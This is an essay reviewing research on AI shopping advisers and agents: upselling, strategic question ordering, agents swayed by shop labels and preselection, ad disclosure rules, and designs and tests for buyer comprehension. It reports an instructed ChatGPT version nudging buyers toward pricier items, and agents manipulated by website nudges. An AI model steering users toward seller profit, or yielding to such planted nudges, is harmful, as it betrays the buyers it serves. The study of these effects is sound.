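In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending even though nobody had asked them to. A version of ChatGPT instructed to push expensive products raised it most, by an average of more than €1 out of €15.

That version's language was slightly more positive and emotional. In an article for ProMarket, Zac and Gal quote its suggestion to someone who wanted a black T-shirt, "why not invest just a bit more", because a better shirt might save money in the long run. This is the same argument as the one for air conditioner B, but without any numbers. The buyer can't work out a break-even value without knowing how much longer the more expensive shirt would last.

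A seller's adviser may serve buyers worse when they speak to it instead of typing. Park, Han and Sela (2026) found in *Splurging with Alexa* that people were more likely to choose a more expensive upgrade through a voice assistant than through a screen. They suggest that listening and dealing with a seemingly rigid system take attention away from the decision.

### Controlling the questions

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an adviser that controls the questions while the user makes every choice. The adviser knows what it earns on each product but not what the user would like. It divides the products into groups, the user picks the group with the highest average value, and the process repeats until one product is left. The user learns what a product is worth to them only when the adviser shows it alone.

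The adviser's best strategy needs only one kind of question: "Do you want this one, or something else?" Suppose a shop sells three machines to two buyers, Ana and Ben. The values below are what each machine is worth to each buyer after subtracting its price.

| Machine | Shop's profit | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Y | $40 | $60 | $0 |
| Z | $10 | $100 | $100 |

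Both buyers would be best off with Z. If the shop offers Y first, Ana takes it because its $60 is more than the $50 average of X and Z. The worthless X lowers that average, so she can't tell that Z is better than Y. If the shop offers X first, she turns it down. With X gone, she compares Y with Z directly and takes Z, so the shop earns $10 instead of $40. Ben, by contrast, takes X if the shop offers it first, but ends up with Z if the shop starts with Y.

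The shop can't tell Ana from Ben, so any fixed order fails badly with one of them. Always starting with X, its most profitable machine, earns only a quarter of what it could have earned from Ana. Varying the order protects it. The best probabilities satisfy

*pᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) × *πₙ*/*πᵢ* = *γ*

for each product that the shop might offer first. Here *pᵢ* is the probability of starting with product *i*, *πᵢ* is the profit on it, *πₙ* is the profit on the least profitable product, and *γ* is the share of the best possible profit that the shop can count on, on average, whatever the buyer likes. In this example, the shop should start with X about 53% of the time and with Y about 47%, which guarantees it about 61%. With *n* products, the guarantee is always at least 1/(*n* − 1).

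In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. That fragility is a problem for the adviser but not necessarily for the buyer, since Ana gets her best machine exactly when the shop's order fails. Varying the order is also only a precaution for a shop that doesn't know its mix of buyers. A shop that knows from its sales records that 90% of its buyers resemble Ben would earn more by always starting with X.

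Having the final choice gives users some protection. In the model, nobody ends up with a product worth less to them than the average of everything on offer. Users who might leave have more protection, because an adviser that doesn't know how good their alternatives are does best to give every product some chance of appearing. But if users accept the selection without questioning it and have no alternatives, the adviser does best to show them only its most profitable product.

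### When the buyer delegates the purchase

A buyer who lets an AI agent do the shopping gives up that final choice, and the shop can then try to steer the agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop on a mock shopping website that displayed eight products in two rows. The researchers told the agents only that the buyer wanted, say, a good stapler and had no particular requirements. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

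All three agents favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The table shows the effect of a label on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
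|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents slightly penalized products labeled as ads but gave a lot of weight to the shop's own "Overall Pick" endorsement. A seller could still gain from advertising, because the better position it buys can outweigh the penalty. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Also telling them to put price first reduced the weight they gave to "Overall Pick", but some of the position effect remained.

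These are 2025 models, and an update can change their preferences. One new version of Gemini switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. But later agents are still easy to steer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents normally chose a given product about half the time, but chose it 92% of the time when the website had preselected it. Agents that reasoned more still chose the preselected product 86% of the time, and the extra reasoning seems to have made them easier to influence with a different kind of nudge, aimed at deliberate thinking.

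Agents can be easier to sway than people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models with nudges such as "This product is a best seller!" The same nudges shifted the choices of 30 people by about 10 percentage points, and agents often reacted several times as strongly. These agents knew nothing about the buyer's preferences, so they may have relied on the shop's labels to judge which products were good. That may also be why the agents on the imitation website gave less weight to "Overall Pick" once they knew to put price first. Allouah and colleagues advise buyers to state such preferences, though the results on position suggest that this won't remove every bias.

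### Does a seller want a good match?

Shops can reasonably reply that an adviser steering buyers to the wrong product costs the shop money in the end, because buyers who get the right product are less likely to return it and more likely to come back.

The reply holds when buyers can tell they got bad advice and can easily shop elsewhere. In the example, B earns the shop $40 more than A. If keeping Tom's sister as a customer is worth $200 in future profit, steering her to B is profitable only if the chance of losing her over it is below 20%. She would know within a day if shoes hurt, but she may never find out that she was steered to the wrong air conditioner.

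Even buyers who find out may not react much. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books the chatbots had been promoting, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) found that people chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm served only them. But in an earlier version of the paper, Schleef reports that people underestimated how much a better algorithm would help them, which weakens the pressure on shops to provide one.

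How the adviser earns its money also matters. In a theoretical model, Kumar, Manshadi and Tumu (2026), *How Much Should a Conversational Recommender System Converse?*, find that an adviser that serves buyers asks more questions when a good match is worth a lot to people with unusual needs, even if such people are rare. An adviser designed only to make sales recommends the mainstream option to everyone after few or no questions, because a sale counts the same however much the buyer gains from it.

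An adviser on commission has a reason to ask buyers more questions, because better matching lets sellers charge more. Buyers then get products that suit them better, but the higher prices can leave them worse off overall.

### Advertising and its disclosure

Major AI advisers have begun showing ads. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google uses both the question and the AI's answer to select ads for AI Overviews. A buyer who explains their needs to get better advice may therefore also help advertisers reach them.

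In the United States, the main rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive advertising in any medium. Wu and colleagues point out that the commission's guidance covers rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment, and ads that hide important information such as fees. An adviser that conceals a sponsorship could therefore already be breaking the law. Senator Edward Markey has also introduced a bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, that would ban advertising to minors in chatbots.

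These rules are better suited to an adviser that hides a payment than to one that asks a slanted question or assumes a generous budget. Zac and Gal argue that consumer law concentrates on false claims, omissions and recognisable ads. They suggest requiring advisers to act in the user's interest, much as a fiduciary must. Salvi and colleagues want companies to separate recommendations from advertising and let independent auditors inspect the adviser's instructions.

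Auditors would have to test the same version of an AI adviser that buyers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for programmers cited mostly different websites from the consumer versions. The consumer version of ChatGPT stated a personal preference for a product in 79% of the answers that recommended one, compared with 7% for Gemini. Repeating a request could change the recommended product, so an auditor would need to ask many times to tell bias from chance.

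## What keeps a buyer thinking once the gaps are filled?

An audit can show that an adviser favours one product, but usually only the buyer can tell when its advice is based on a wrong picture of their life. Designers have suggested several ways to keep buyers thinking after the adviser has filled the gaps. All of them require some effort from the buyer, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than shopping.

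### One answer written three ways

Suppose a buyer asks whether to get air conditioner A or B for a bedroom. The adviser assumes 750 hours of use a year, electricity at $0.16 per kilowatt-hour and ten years of use. It could present the same calculation in three ways:

- With silent assumptions: "Get B. It costs more to buy but saves you $150 over ten years."
- With the assumptions listed: "Get B. It saves you $150, assuming you run it 750 hours a year, pay $0.16 per kilowatt-hour and keep it for ten years. You can change any of these."
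- With the break-even value: "Get B if you'll run it more than about 375 hours a year, or six hours a day for two months. Otherwise get A. If your electricity costs less than $0.16, the threshold is higher."

With the first version, the buyer can follow the advice or ignore it, but someone who needs only 200 hours has no figure to correct. The second version lets the buyer correct a wrong figure but doesn't show whether the correction would affect the recommendation. For example, changing 750 hours to 600 would change the total but not the recommendation.

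With the third version, buyers need to know only whether their use is above or below 375 hours, and the same answer lets them advise a sister with cooler summers. Buyers who can't tell would lose little by choosing wrong, because A is only $10 cheaper at 350 hours and B is only $10 cheaper at 400.

### Assumptions the buyer can edit

When someone corrects a chatbot's assumption, the original usually stays in the conversation and can still influence later answers. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes a prototype that changes the earlier messages instead. A buyer could type "change 750 hours to 200", and the model would rewrite the whole conversation to match.

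Seventeen volunteers, 15 of them technology professionals, tried the prototype and an ordinary chat. They found it easier with the prototype to make corrections and see which assumptions were in effect. In sample conversations, an average of 71% of the ordinary transcript was out of date after the corrections, while the prototype's rewritten transcript had no outdated text.

Nobody checked whether the volunteers could name the assumptions. Rewriting the conversation can also hide how a correction affected the recommendation, and Barry and Hines acknowledge that an interface would have to show what changed. A shopping adviser could do this by showing the old and new totals side by side.

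Editing has also helped people doing data analysis. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that people could better check and steer an AI's work when the AI split the task into goals and assumptions they could edit.

### Showing what would change the answer

*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical tool that comes close to giving a break-even value. The tool is adapted from a program that predicts how well back pain treatments will work. It recalculates the prediction for every combination of patient details, finds the smallest change with the largest effect, and generates a question about it for the clinician. One question is whether the patient's expected recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from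 23% to 46%.

Six spine specialists were lukewarm about the questions, mostly because they raised points the specialists already considered or thought less important. The specialists expected novices to benefit more. That is encouraging for shoppers, since most people rarely buy an air conditioner and are closer to novices. The specialists also wanted questions that people could answer without too much effort.

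In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in each plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

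People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who asked "what if?", but not reliably fewer than those who did neither exercise. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half those of the group with no exercise. The tasks with mistakes also appeared easier in this analysis, although the unadjusted scores show that they were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence for either exercise.

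It also provides little evidence about break-even values, because the "what if" group had to imagine the effects of a change, whereas a break-even value gives the buyer those effects. Some of the 12 people in a separate interview study found this kind of imagining tiring or disruptive.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An older idea is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise. These three delays worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

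| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, delaying its suggestion more than tripled the share of right answers, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The delay barely changed overall scores, which implies that it also made people slightly less likely to follow the AI's good advice.

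People found the systems with a delay more complex. People who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose the most popular design might leave buyers more exposed to the AI's mistakes. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted whether people chose the best replacement, the delays clearly helped only those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

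Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that whether early access to a chatbot helps depends on how much time people have. They gave 393 people a set of documents of varying reliability and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote worse essays than those who had no chatbot or got one only for the last third of the time, and they also remembered less of the documents. With only 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start led to better essays. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they would be poor judges of which kind of access helped them.

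If someone is spending a weekend choosing a car, an adviser might therefore ask which one they are leaning towards and why. It should probably just answer a buyer who is in a shop because their air conditioner at home is broken.

### Questions instead of explanations

An adviser could also turn its explanation into a question. For example, "B saves money because it draws less power" could become "If you need cooling for only three weeks a year, will B's lower power draw pay for itself?"

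*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Questions helped them recognise flawed statements more than explanations did, even though the system giving the explanations was always correct. But people can find a flaw in an argument by rereading it, while a buyer can't answer the question about B without some numbers. Microsoft recommends such questions in its design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

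The largest test with a more recent model is *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company. It analysed answers from about 1,700 adults in the UK and 2,100 in the US, randomly assigned to four groups. The first had no AI. The second could consult an adviser built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send the adviser at least one message before answering, although BIT's summary says this group saw advice by default. The fourth also had to send a message, but to an adviser that BIT had instructed to prompt reflection instead of giving answers, with questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

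Most of the problems included a detail that shouldn't affect the choice. In one problem, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Some had paid a non-refundable $300 and others $30, but the free room was the better choice either way. The table shows how many percentage points such details shifted people's choices, so lower is better.

| Detail that shouldn't matter | No adviser | Optional adviser | Required adviser | Reflective adviser |
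|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on a meeting room | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| One bad trip on the more reliable route | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| An extra, plainly inferior magazine subscription | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The required adviser made a statistically significant difference in all three rows, and the reflective adviser in none. The required adviser also nearly removed the influence of a random number on people's estimates of daily births in the US, while the reflective adviser had no clear effect. The reflective adviser's only significant benefit was on a moral dilemma, where people were more consistent in judging two similar ways of sacrificing one person to save five.

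The magazine result suggests that people who were required to use the adviser were mostly following its answers. In BIT's own trials, the adviser sometimes identified that the inferior subscription was there to make the expensive one look good, but still recommended the expensive one.

BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone two new problems, about gym classes and a cinema ticket, that resembled the earlier ones. No group did measurably better than another. The required adviser had helped people ignore money already spent on a meeting room, but they showed no sign of having learned to do the same with a cinema ticket.

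With the required and reflective advisers, the median time rose from six minutes without AI to nearly ten. The share who finished fell from 94% to 70% with the required adviser and 65% with the reflective one. Those who quit differed from those who finished, and BIT warns that some results could shrink or reverse under worst-case assumptions.

The reflective adviser's questions prompted people to think harder but gave them little new information. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against open-ended prompts than against questions that include the result of a calculation, such as "Will you run it more than 375 hours a year?"

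Answering an AI's questions can take longer than following its instructions, even when people don't find it harder. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people took about twice as long to revise a maths problem when an AI asked them questions as when it showed them what to change, but they did not rate the work as significantly harder.

### Offering options to react to

An adviser can also show examples to buyers who don't yet know what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, trained models to help such users. A simulated user starts with a vague wish, such as a poem about an animal, and has more specific wishes it hasn't discovered yet, such as that the animal be a pet, and then that the pet be a cat. The user can express one of these wishes only after the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that fits it. Near misses also help a little,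 because people learn from seeing what they don't want. The assistant earns a point for each wish it uncovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

In simulated writing and drawing tasks, the trained models uncovered around 10% more than the best alternatives. Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of a small model. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for one that had only instructions to help users discover what they wanted. If the groups were the same size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. People also tended to finish sooner with the trained version, though some found its options overwhelming.

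An adviser trained this way might offer "cheaper and quieter" or "lower bills but noisier" instead of asking for a decibel limit. But its reward would depend on how many wishes it uncovered, not on whether the buyer understood what they would have to give up for each one. Kim and colleagues also assume that users are already inclined towards the wishes they discover, so the training can't teach a model to avoid planting new ones.

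### Saying how sure the adviser is

An adviser can state its confidence and leave the buyer to decide how much to check. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference, but red highlighting helped people comparing cars.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. They gave 192 people hard medical questions and a 2024 OpenAI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more. A score for the whole answer, or for each step of its reasoning, instead lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The scores for each step also made people check outside sources less. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

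In shopping, a single confidence score also doesn't show why the adviser is unsure. If B is cheaper only for heavy users, and 70% of buyers are heavy users, an adviser could truthfully say it is 70% sure that B is cheaper, but buyers couldn't tell from that which group they are in. If the adviser instead said, "I'm not sure, because I don't know how often you'll run it," they would know what to find out.

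### Which designs have researchers tested on comprehension?

None of these studies tested comprehension of a recommendation, though a few came close.

| Design | What researchers measured | Evidence on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions the buyer can edit | Ease and clarity; checking of data analysis | None |
| Break-even value | Six clinicians' views of a similar question | None; still a proposal for shopping |
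| Deciding before seeing advice | Accuracy, essay quality, memory | Partial; tests on documents, not on a recommendation |
| Explanations as questions | Recognising flawed statements | Partial; tests of logic, not of a purchase |
| Adviser that prompts reflection | Choices with the AI and after its removal | Indirect; no measurable carry-over |
| Options to react to | Satisfaction and time | None |
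| Stated uncertainty | Agreement, confidence, checking and accuracy | None |

### Showing only the assumptions that matter

All these designs demand effort from buyers who came to the adviser to save it. Many will skip a long list of assumptions, as most people overlooked the electricity price on the appliance labels. People can also drop out when an adviser insists on a conversation, as BIT's figures show.

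An adviser can answer much of this objection by showing only the assumptions that could change the choice. It can find them by varying each assumption and checking at what point A becomes cheaper than B.

| Assumption | Value used | A becomes cheaper | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use a year | 750 | Below 375 | Show it |
| Years of use | 10 | Below 5 | Show it to a tenant who may leave the unit behind |
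| Electricity price per kWh | $0.16 | Below $0.08 | Leave it out if nobody nearby pays so little |
| B's power draw | 0.75 kW | Above 0.875 kW | Look it up |

An adviser can leave out an assumption that can't change the buyer's choice without making a silent omission. It can still link to the full list for anyone who wants it. It can also list the points the buyer must know before writing, so that a short answer includes them.

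However, varying one assumption at a time can miss combinations that change which option is cheaper. B is still $30 cheaper at 450 hours if electricity costs $0.16, and $75 cheaper at 750 hours if it costs $0.12. But at 450 hours and $0.12, A is $15 cheaper, so the adviser has to test combinations of plausible values.

Sometimes the adviser can combine two assumptions into one statement. Air conditioner A draws one kilowatt, so its yearly running cost is the hours of use multiplied by the electricity price. Over ten years, B is cheaper whenever A would cost more than $60 a year to run, whatever the mix of hours and price. That is shorter than listing both assumptions, but few buyers know what an air conditioner costs them each year, so many will still find "six hours a day for two months" more useful.

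The adviser also has to judge which values are plausible, and it may judge badly or in a seller's favour. If it decides that everyone runs an air conditioner for at least 400 hours, it will hide the one assumption Tom's sister needed to see. So it should lean towards showing hours of use even when it expects them not to matter.

The same method works for some preferences. When A is quieter, for example, the adviser can tell a heavy user to choose A if the quiet is worth more than $15 a year to them.

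## How can we measure whether the buyer understands the decision better?

Researchers have to test buyers' understanding of the decision to find out whether any of these designs improves it. Most studies instead measure something easier, such as whether people liked the advice, felt sure of it, followed it or chose well.

### Why the usual measures fall short

Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding because people can like bad advice. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people rated the AI tool well above the search engine, even though the AI tool led about half of them to the wrong car in one comparison.

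Confidence is no more reliable as a measure of understanding. Johnson and colleagues found it almost unrelated to whether people chose the cheapest health plan, and AI advice can raise it while making people less accurate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

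In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later one, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 and cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. The AI in that experiment was right far less often than a typical adviser, so we can't infer from it how accuracy would change in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that people can become much more confident without knowing more.

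Asking people how well they understand has the same weakness. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts about an AI's decisions led people to rate their own understanding and trust higher. The ratings could have risen because the explanations taught people something or because they sounded reassuring.

Acceptance can even be a sign that someone hasn't understood. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who were unsure whether they could solve the problems themselves accepted wrong answers most often when the explanation was a short summary of the AI's reasoning. People who had no idea how to solve a problem did better with an explanation than with the solution alone, so explanations aren't harmful in general.

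A correct choice is a poor substitute for a test of the buyer's understanding. A buyer who copies the adviser is right whenever the adviser is, and one who picks between two machines at random is right half the time. People may also choose well only while they have help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who judged true and false information over four weeks. They were more accurate with the AI's help, but their accuracy on new items without it fell over that time.

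The table shows which outcomes the main experiments on advice and defaults measured. A dash means the outcome is not among the study's main results.

| Study | Choice quality | Satisfaction or confidence | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, health plans | Extra cost of the chosen plan | Confidence | Only before the choice |
| Davis and Metcalf, appliance labels | Lifetime cost | – | Which electricity price the label used |
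| Saracay and colleagues, CoShop | Whether simulated buyers picked their target | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions | Whether people accepted flawed answers | Satisfaction and trust | – |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, cars | Whether people picked the right car | Rating of the experience | – |
| Allu and Kagan, events | Dollar value of the ticket | Satisfaction | – |
| Bean and colleagues, medical advice | Whether people chose the right care | – | Partial; naming a relevant condition |
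| Ross and colleagues, financial beliefs | – | – | Partial; change in a false belief |
| Salvi and colleagues, e-books | Whether people kept the book or took a dollar | Both | – |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Whether people picked the right ingredient | Trust and complexity | – |
| BIT, reflective adviser | Influence of irrelevant details | – | Indirect; new problems without the adviser |
| *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, planned | Match with experts' choices | Confidence | – |

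None of these studies asked people after the choice how the recommendation would change if the facts changed.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often discover how little they understand only when they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. In their study, which Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

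People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found that children also overestimate their understanding, and that people do the same with social mechanisms, such as the effects of proposed policies.

A buyer who has just read that B "draws less power, so it saves money" might rate their understanding at 6. If they then had to explain where the $150 comes from, they might say "it uses less electricity" and realise that they don't know how the hours of use affect that figure.

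Access to an adviser could make a buyer's illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

A fall in someone's rating of their own understanding shows that they have noticed a gap in their knowledge, but not how much they knew. To find that out, a researcher has to compare the rating with a test score. People have an illusion of understanding when they believe they understand more than the test shows. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI after reading explanations of its decisions, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

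In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) found that students who had to apply the content of a physics video to a new situation overestimated their understanding less than students who only watched it. Students who knew little physics beforehand were the most prone to overestimate their understanding, and most air-conditioner buyers similarly start with little knowledge of what they are buying.

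### A test for the air-conditioner buyer

Suppose an adviser has recommended B based on 750 hours of use a year for ten years and an electricity price of $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. The buyer closes the chat and answers these questions, using a calculator so that the test doesn't measure mental arithmetic.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How many hours of use a year did the adviser assume? | 750, or "it didn't say" if the adviser kept the figure to itself |
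| 2. Your use could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000 hours, and your electricity price from $0.12 to $0.20. Changing one at a time, which matters most to the recommendation? | Hours. At 200 hours A is $70 cheaper, but at $0.12 B is still $75 cheaper |
| 3. What happens if electricity prices halve? | A and B cost the same over ten years |
| 4. At $0.16, where is the break-even value? | 375 hours a year |
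| 5. C costs $200 and draws 1.2 kilowatts. D costs $320 and draws 0.9. You would run either for 150 hours a year at $0.20 for ten years. Which is cheaper overall? | C, by $30 |
| 6. A neighbour who also pays $0.20 is choosing between C and D. Which is cheaper for the neighbour over ten years? | You can't tell without the hours of use |

The first question tests only memory. The second has to give ranges because halving any one of the hours, the price or the years of use would exactly cancel B's advantage. Hours matter most only because they vary more between buyers than the other two do.

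The fifth question identifies buyers who have only learned that the efficient machine is better, because here the cheaper one is the better choice. The sixth identifies those who don't realise that the answer depends on use. Maria would probably fail both, and Tom would have a good chance of passing.

A week later, the buyer takes the test again with new machines, still without the adviser. E costs $250 and draws 0.8 kilowatts, while F costs $350 and draws 0.6. At 400 hours a year and $0.25 per kilowatt-hour, F costs $100 less in total over ten years, so a buyer who has learned to always pick the lower price tag will choose the wrong machine.

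The best single measure is whether the buyer gets both of the last two questions right a week later. If each question offers three answers (one machine, the other, or "can't tell"), someone guessing at random has a one-in-nine chance of getting both right.

### Scoring calibration

The test should also ask the buyer how likely each answer is to be right. The simplest calibration score is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers. If the confidence ratings in the film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues can be read as percentages, people were overconfident by about 2 percentage points without AI and about 66 with it.

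An average can hide a lot, though. Suppose three buyers each get three of five questions right.

| Buyer | Confidence in the three right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Average confidence minus score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Third | 80% | 30% | 0 | 0.06 |

The first buyer is overconfident. The other two look equally well calibrated on average, but only the third has some idea which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared difference between the buyer's confidence in each answer, written as a fraction, and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The third buyer's score is (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.3²) ÷ 5 = 0.06.

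On a five-question test, one lucky guess raises a buyer's score by 20 percentage points, so researchers should compare the averages of large groups rather than judge individuals.

### How medicine measures an informed choice

Medical researchers have for decades faced a similar problem in measuring whether patient decision aids improve patients' understanding. These aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a medical choice, explain the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

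Compared with usual care, patient decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and they felt better informed. But they didn't regret their decisions any less, so measuring regret alone would have missed these improvements.

Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* found that the aids probably also helped people choose in line with their informed values, but rated the evidence only moderately certain because few of the trials measured this. The review's search for trials ended in March 2022, so it provides little evidence about today's AI advisers. It does show that well-organised information can improve people's scores on knowledge tests across many kinds of decision.

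*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) compares the instruments that such trials use. The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice combines an eight-question knowledge test, a short scale of attitudes to a screening test, and a record of whether the person was screened. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their attitude.

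In the air conditioner example, a heavy user makes an informed choice if they know B would save them $150 but buy A because they care more about quiet. The choice is not informed if a buyer who cares just as much about quiet picks A for its lower price tag, without having thought about running costs. Purchase records would look the same for both buyers, and a test of arithmetic alone would not show how their values affected their choices.

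Another instrument, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, comes closest to measuring an illusion of understanding. It has 20 questions on what patients know about a clinical trial they have joined and 14 on how well they feel they understand it, with a separate score out of 100 for each part. In the knowledge part, an answer of "unsure" earns 50 points, compared with 100 for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

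Sprosen and colleagues found no agreement on how to define or measure an informed choice, and pass marks for "good" knowledge vary. The choice of pass mark can create or hide a difference between groups. If everyone in one group scores 7 out of 13 and everyone in another scores 8, only the second group passes with a mark of 8, but both groups pass with a mark of 7. *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, a trial plan, sets the pass mark at 8 out of 13 in advance, so researchers can't later pick whichever mark gives the best result.

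### Testing people on unseen cases

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, ran the study that comes closest so far to the test for buyers, although it was about credit, not shopping. An AI scored how likely applicants were to get a higher credit card limit, and participants saw one of two explanations of its scores. One was a chart showing how much each detail about an applicant, such as their record of paying on time, had raised or lowered the score. The other was a set of curves showing how the score would change if one detail changed.

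In interviews with nine people, participants filled gaps in the explanations with their own assumptions. All nine used the curves to decide which details had mattered most to the applicant's score, although the curves don't show this. One reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important detail. Giving participants the missing information didn't reliably correct them, because nobody had told them why their first reading was wrong. A buyer could similarly read "B saves you $150" and assume B would save anyone $150.

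The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people. One group saw only the explanation. The others also asked a chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants. When the explanation couldn't answer a question, one version of the chatbot described the explanation's limits. The full version also supplied a different explanation that could help.

The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

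| Share of right answers | Explanation only | Chatbot described limits | Chatbot also gave another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, answerable questions | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Chart, "cannot tell" questions | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16% | 34% | 61% |

The chatbot did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand. People who heard only about the chart's limits rated the same chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. But they understood it better, so a company that relied on those ratings would have dropped a helpful feature.

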